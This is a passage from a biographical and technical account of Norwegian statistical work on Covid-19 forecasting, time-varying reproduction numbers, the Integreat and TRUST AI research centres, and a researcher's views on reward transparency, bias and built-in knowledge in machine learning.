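Hospitals needed to know how many beds and intensive care places to prepare, and the model gave them forecasts for each county three weeks ahead. The government also used the forecasts when deciding on restrictions.

The researchers tested the model on five dates between September 2020 and April 2021. It predicted admissions in each county better than either a version with a single national R or a repeat of the figures from the last two weeks. The national version was slightly better for the whole country one week ahead, but not two or three weeks ahead. The forecast intervals for admissions contained about as many of the real figures as they should have, but those for positive tests contained too few.

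The test covered only five dates and was somewhat easier than the real task because the researchers used complete historical data. During the pandemic, the latest figures were always incomplete, so the team had to estimate how many cases were still missing.

The forecasts assumed that policy and behaviour would stay the same. The one from 1 April 2021 was too high for Viken and for the country as a whole, because new restrictions in late March had not yet affected the data. A forecast that turns out too high can still be useful if it persuades the government to act. Its accuracy is then harder to judge, since nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

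When the model used positive tests as well as admissions, its forecasts of admissions were consistently too low. Forecasts based on admissions alone were more accurate on average but also more uncertain. The model's estimate that testing found 55–70% of cases was also doubtful, because a large Norwegian antibody study suggested about 90%.

### A new reproduction number every day

A model in which R changes only on chosen dates will miss a sudden change on any other date. Storvik, Palomares and colleagues (2022), in *A sequential Monte Carlo approach to estimate a time varying reproduction number*, let R change every day. ABC works poorly with so many unknown values, and the team had found it "essentially impossible" to get MCMC to converge for the Covid-19 model. Geir Storvik is a statistician at the University of Oslo, and BigInsight helped to fund the work.

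Sequential Monte Carlo runs many simulated epidemics, in this case 20,000. Each has its own R, which changes a little at random every day. The computer moves all the epidemics forward by one day and calculates how probable the day's admissions and positive tests are in each. It then draws a new set of 20,000 from the old one. An epidemic that makes the data twice as probable gets twice as many copies on average, and those that fit the data worst disappear. When new data arrive, the computer can continue from the day before instead of starting again. A run covering 500 days took about five hours on 128 processor cores.

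Infected people who went to hospital did so about 14 days after infection on average, so the method uses up to 24 days of later data to estimate R for a given day. The most recent estimates are the least certain, and the team treated those from a week earlier as the most reliable. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health included the results in its weekly reports.

The estimates showed the effect of the autumn 2020 restrictions, when R fell in two stages from about 1.5 to below 1 in roughly three weeks. Storvik and colleagues concluded that the second tightening had been necessary. That is plausible, but the model contains no information about what people would have done if the restrictions had not been tightened again.

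The team compared three rules for how R changes from day to day. The best-fitting rule pulls R back towards 1. As estimated, it typically lowers an R of 1.5 to 1.26 the next day and 1.01 after a week. Storvik and colleagues considered this reasonable for Norway, where the government intervened quickly when R rose and reopened when it fell. A three-week forecast therefore includes the assumption that the authorities will keep the epidemic under control, which could be dangerous if they used the forecast to decide whether to act. The forecast from 1 July 2021 correctly predicted that cases would grow, but it was only one forecast.

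*A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (2025), a tutorial on sequential Monte Carlo for epidemics, cites the Norwegian work.

### The discussion at the Royal Statistical Society

The Royal Statistical Society held a discussion of the paper on 16 June 2022, as announced in Statistics Views' *June 2022 Royal Statistical Society Discussion Meeting*. The society's journal published the comments the following year. Most were friendly, and one discussant particularly liked the treatment of uncertainty. EpiEstim, a popular program for estimating R, had given similar values from the same test data but with much narrower intervals, and earlier work had already found that it understated uncertainty.

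Other discussants suspected that the Norwegian intervals were too narrow as well. The team had taken several of the model's parameters from its earlier analysis of the same epidemic and treated them as known. Using the data twice can make R look more certain than it is. The discussants suggested estimating these parameters from the first wave and fixing them only for the second. The team acknowledges in the paper that it ignores the uncertainty in the fixed parameters "for simplicity".

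Other questions concerned the use of one R for the whole country and possible conflicts between hospital and test data. Storvik and colleagues planned to give each county its own R. They had also noticed that estimates from hospital data alone differed slightly from estimates based on both sources, probably because the real delays changed during the epidemic while the model kept them nearly constant.

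The sharpest criticism was about the code. In *Arun Chind’s contribution to the Discussion of ‘The Second Discussion Meeting’*, Chind (2023) reported trying to reproduce some results from the published instructions and failing to get the program to run. Chind proposed requiring reviewers to reproduce at least some results before a paper is published. Shortly before publication, after a request from the editor, co-author Alfonso Diz-Lois Palomares showed Chind a working reduced version in a video call. Storvik and colleagues (2023) also replied in the journal. Outsiders still cannot repeat the full analysis, because the phone data and the numbers of imported cases are confidential and the public version contains simulated data instead.

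## Integreat, TRUST and his public views on AI

### Integreat

Integreat, the Norwegian Centre for Knowledge-driven Machine Learning, aims to develop machine learning that starts from existing knowledge, as the cancer and Covid-19 models did. It became a Centre of Excellence on 23 September 2022. According to *Norwegian centre for knowledge driven machine learning*, Glad's 2023 presentation to the mathematics department's alumni, about 160 groups applied, 36 reached the second round and nine won, five of them at the University of Oslo.

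The University of Oslo, UiT The Arctic University of Norway and NR run Integreat together. In its announcement, the centre put the award at €16 million over ten years and planned for 30 researchers, 80 doctoral students and hundreds of master's students. It also warned that "not insignificant cuts" to all the new centres would force it to reduce some activities. The launch, planned for 1 July 2023, took place in September. Frigessi's 2023 CV gives the funding as €4 million a year, two and a half times the announced average. The CV figure may include contributions from the universities and NR, but he gives no breakdown.

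The centre started with nine research themes:

- probabilistic modelling and uncertainty
- logical knowledge in learning
- faster approximations of models and algorithms
- integrative learning
- transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned from one task in another
- causal learning
- language
- explainability and fairness
- ethics

The Norwegian Computing Center (NR) works mainly on explainability and on detecting anomalies in data streams. NR's *The Norwegian Centre for Knowledge-driven Machine Learning* lists monitoring AI systems as one use for these methods. A model's predictions can get worse when the world changes after its training.

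In September 2023, the plan was for Frigessi to direct Integreat for three years, followed by Ingrid Glad. A Research Council podcast in February 2025 presented the two as leading the centre together. Glad was director by July 2026, according to Integreat's advertisement *PhD Fellowships in Knowledge-Driven Machine Learning in Norway (8 positions)*, which also gave the number of researchers as more than 100. The exact date of the handover is unclear. It may have come early, because Frigessi had led TRUST for a year by July 2026.

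### Combining data with knowledge

Most machine learning relies on data alone and has difficulty using what people already know. In *The Norwegian centre for knowledge-driven machine learning*, Glad (2023) wrote that the resulting algorithms are fragile and hard to explain, provide little information about their uncertainty, and need enormous amounts of prepared data and energy. Knowledge could help with all of these problems. It can be exact, such as a physical equation or a rule that two records must belong to the same person, or soft, such as an expert's belief that two things are probably related.

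Glad's example was a website that asks a million users to compare pairs of items. One user prefers film A to film B on Monday, but film B to film A on Friday. The simplest approach is to assume the user was confused and drop both answers, as Vitelli and colleagues did with circular answers about beaches. If the researchers know that similar users tend to share preferences, they can keep whichever answer those users gave. If they also know that people hesitate most between items they like about equally, the contradiction suggests that A and B are close in this user's ranking.

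Suppose a user with a clear favourite between two films picks it 95% of the time, and a user who likes both equally picks each half the time. If each is asked twice, the chance of conflicting answers is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, for the first user and 50% for the second. By Bayes' rule, a contradiction therefore multiplies the odds of indifference over a clear preference by about five. The assumption about similar users is riskier, since it pulls estimates for people with unusual tastes towards the majority. At a logic conference in July 2026, Frigessi and five colleagues presented a comparison of statistical and logical approaches to inconsistency.

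*TVineSynth* (2025), a paper by Elisabeth Griesbauer, Claudia Czado, Frigessi and Ingrid Hobæk Haff from Frigessi's time at Integreat, presents a way to generate synthetic data that aims to protect privacy. Hospitals often cannot share patients' records, but they can publish synthetic data, made-up records with similar statistical patterns. Some of the patterns that make the data useful can also reveal private facts. Differential privacy, a common protection, adds random noise, which can make the data much less useful for prediction. *TVineSynth* uses pair-copulas instead. It arranges the variables so that the lower levels of the model hold the links most useful for prediction, and removes the higher levels, which hold links that could expose someone.

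For example, suppose a patient's income and the house prices in their area each have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome of a treatment, and 0.8 with each other. If all three are normally distributed and the model keeps only the two correlations with the outcome, the correlation between income and house prices falls to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. House prices then explain 6% of the variation in income instead of 64%, so the synthetic data are little help to someone trying to guess a patient's income from their address. Income and house prices each keep their correlation with the outcome, but together they now seem to explain 40% of its variation, when the true figure is 28%.

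The researchers tested their method against attackers trying to find out whether a certain person was in the original data, or to infer a sensitive fact about that person. The method balanced privacy and usefulness better than its competitors on both simulated and real data, according to the abstract in the Norwegian Computing Center's list of Frigessi's publications. The theoretical argument for its privacy covers only the inference of sensitive facts, and only when these are continuous quantities such as income. Differential privacy gives a broader guarantee by limiting what any attacker can learn from one person's presence in the data.

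### TRUST

On 11 June 2025, the Research Council of Norway chose TRUST as one of six national AI centres from 50 applicants. Each centre can receive up to 200 million kroner (about €17 million) over five years, according to the council's *The Norwegian government's billion-kroner investment*. That maximum is close to Integreat's award, which covers a period twice as long.

The University of Oslo, NR and the research institute SINTEF lead TRUST, which has 77 other partners, according to the Norwegian Computing Center's *The Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI*. At least nine of BigInsight's partners joined, including DNB, Gjensidige, the tax administration and NAV. The consortium also includes the national police, immigration and court administrations, which make or support decisions with serious consequences for individuals. Geir Kjetil Sandve of the University of Oslo is a co-director, and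 Rwanda's health ministry takes part as a research node, according to DHIS2's *HISP Centre researchers are part of new Norwegian national centre* (2025).

TRUST's stated aim is AI that is accurate, interpretable, inclusive, fair, safe, sustainable and well governed. Its researchers come from statistics, computer science, law, the social sciences and philosophy. They plan to test their results in areas such as health care, transport and public administration, with help from users and citizens. NUPI, the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, will study how democracies respond to disinformation and how states and companies compete over AI. The geotechnical institute NGI plans to work on natural hazards and construction, according to its *We’re happy to be one of the research partners* (2025). The University of Bergen's *Participating in the AI Centre TRUST* (2025) announced that a group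 specialising in tort and insurance law is also taking part.

This is a lot to cover with one grant. If TRUST divided the money equally, each of its 80 partners would get 500,000 kroner a year, less than the salary of one doctoral student. The actual shares will be very different, because many partners are there to use the research and some help to pay for it. Even so, NUPI described itself as a junior partner and valued the centre partly as a base for applying for new funding.

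TRUST was due to begin work in early 2026. That summer Integreat advertised eight doctoral posts, and TRUST was partly funding four of them. The advertisement does not identify the four, but the eight topics include measuring bias in models that handle images and text, and tracing a language model's output back to its training data. Half of the projects will not start before January 2027, so it is too early to judge TRUST by its research.

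### Frigessi's views on AI

Frigessi has been optimistic about AI in public, with reservations. In the abstract of a seminar in Bergen, *What I currently think about machine learning in health* (Frigessi, 2020), he predicted that machine learning "will lead to better health in the world". He planned to discuss bias, "slow-AI" and the difference between dynamic and hard-coded intelligence, mostly with examples from his breast cancer models. He also asked whether researchers should explain black-box models, as BigInsight did, or stop using them.

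His most specific proposal concerns the reward, the quantity an algorithm learns to increase. In *Supporting the AI revolution*, the abstract of a talk at the University of Oslo, Frigessi (2023) argued that the reward, like biased data, can cause discrimination, and that regulation should insist on transparency about the reward. He also praised code sharing because it speeds up AI research and lets people understand precisely what an algorithm's goal is. The title of his lecture at Norway's National Library that year, *The AI algorithm that you are using has its own agenda*, probably refers to the same idea.

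A medical alarm shows how much can depend on the reward. A program estimates the risk p that a patient has a dangerous infection and must decide whether to alert a doctor. If M is the harm from missing a case and F the harm from a false alarm, staying silent causes an average harm of p × M and an alert causes (1 − p) × F. The program should therefore alert the doctor when p is greater than F/(F + M). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed case is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 0.1. For a patient with a risk of 0.3, the program alerts the doctor only in the second case, although the data and the estimated risk are the same in both.

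The reward can also treat groups differently when the data are perfectly accurate. Suppose 90% of patients belong to one group and 10% to another, and the algorithm can learn either of two rules:

| | Errors in the larger group | Errors in the smaller group | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Rule B | 8% | 8% | 8% |

An algorithm trained to minimise total errors will choose rule A, which is wrong for almost a third of the smaller group. If the loss gave the two groups equal weight, the average error rate would be 17.5% for rule A and 8% for rule B, so the algorithm would choose B. Someone has to decide how to count the errors, and patients cannot object to that decision if they don't know about it. Integreat shares this concern, and Glad's presentation listed biased loss functions and rewards among the problems of current machine learning.

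The alarm also depends on good statistics, because a threshold of 0.1 makes sense only if about 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 0.1 have the infection. Frigessi stressed AI's need for statistics when he received the NORA award in 2024. He also told the University of Oslo that he had become a statistician to improve people's lives by modelling reality and inventing methods with a sound theoretical basis, and that this is what AI is about. By that definition, much of his earlier work was AI. He hoped that Integreat's methods would make AI more reliable in clinical medicine.

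In the 2023 abstract, Frigessi called the AI revolution beneficial under certain conditions and warned that a "conservative counter-revolution" was developing. He did not list the conditions there, though transparency about the reward is presumably one. He does not appear to have commented publicly on catastrophic risks from AI.

### What a disclosed reward leaves out

A regulator who knows what a model was rewarded for still does not know what it has learned. For example, a hospital might train a model to detect pneumonia on X-rays and reward it for correct diagnoses. If doctors use a portable scanner for the sickest patients, the model may learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. It would then score well in that hospital but fail in one that uses portable scanners for everyone.

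Large language models are an even clearer example. In the first stage of training, most of them learn to predict the next word of a text. This loss function is public knowledge, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from it about how a finished model will treat a job applicant. In later stages, the reward often comes from a second model trained to imitate human ratings. A developer who disclosed that model would be disclosing another black box, and a regulator would also need the ratings and the instructions the raters followed.

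Disclosing the training reward might not be enough even for the simple medical alarm. Many developers train a model only to estimate risks accurately and let the hospital set the threshold. The reward then doesn't include the decision about how much a missed case matters, so a useful disclosure rule would also have to cover thresholds.

Disclosing the reward is still worthwhile, even though it is not enough. Frigessi described the reward as one potential source of discrimination, alongside biased data, and did not claim that transparency about it would reveal every fault. Disclosure also takes little effort. Testing can show that a model makes more mistakes for one group, but the reward can show whether its developers built in that trade-off, which matters for deciding who is responsible and how to correct it. The EU's AI Act, adopted the year after his abstract appeared, requires technical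 documentation for high-risk systems that includes what the system is designed to optimise for, although this goes to the authorities and not to the public.

### Built-in knowledge and computing power

A different objection to Integreat's programme is that building human knowledge into AI helps at first but holds it back later. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued this in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers spent years encoding what experts knew, but general methods that could use more computing power then overtook their systems. Language models have since strengthened Sutton's case, because they learned grammar from huge amounts of text without linguists writing down the rules.

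Sutton's examples come from fields where data are plentiful or a computer can generate them, as when a chess program plays against itself millions of times. The breast cancer model, however, had data from five patients, and Norway had only one first wave of Covid-19. More computing power cannot supply the missing observations. But a general model may make up for some of them with what it has learned from other data, so the reply to Sutton becomes weaker as such models improve.

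Another advantage of built-in knowledge is that people can criticise it. The statisticians who discussed the Norwegian Covid-19 model could question its fixed parameters because the team had written them down. Similar assumptions would have been harder to challenge if a neural network had learned them from data.

Work from 2026 suggests that the two approaches can complement each other. Kraus, Huk and Czado kept the built-in structure of a pair-copula model and used a neural network only to correct it where it was too rigid.

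Integreat also works with general methods. Four of the eight doctoral projects it advertised in 2026 involve large general-purpose models. One aims to give models of images and text an explicit map of the objects in a picture and how they relate. Sutton's argument concerns the long run, so showing that the map improves today's models would not refute it. A better test would be to repeat the experiment with a much larger model and see whether the map still helps.
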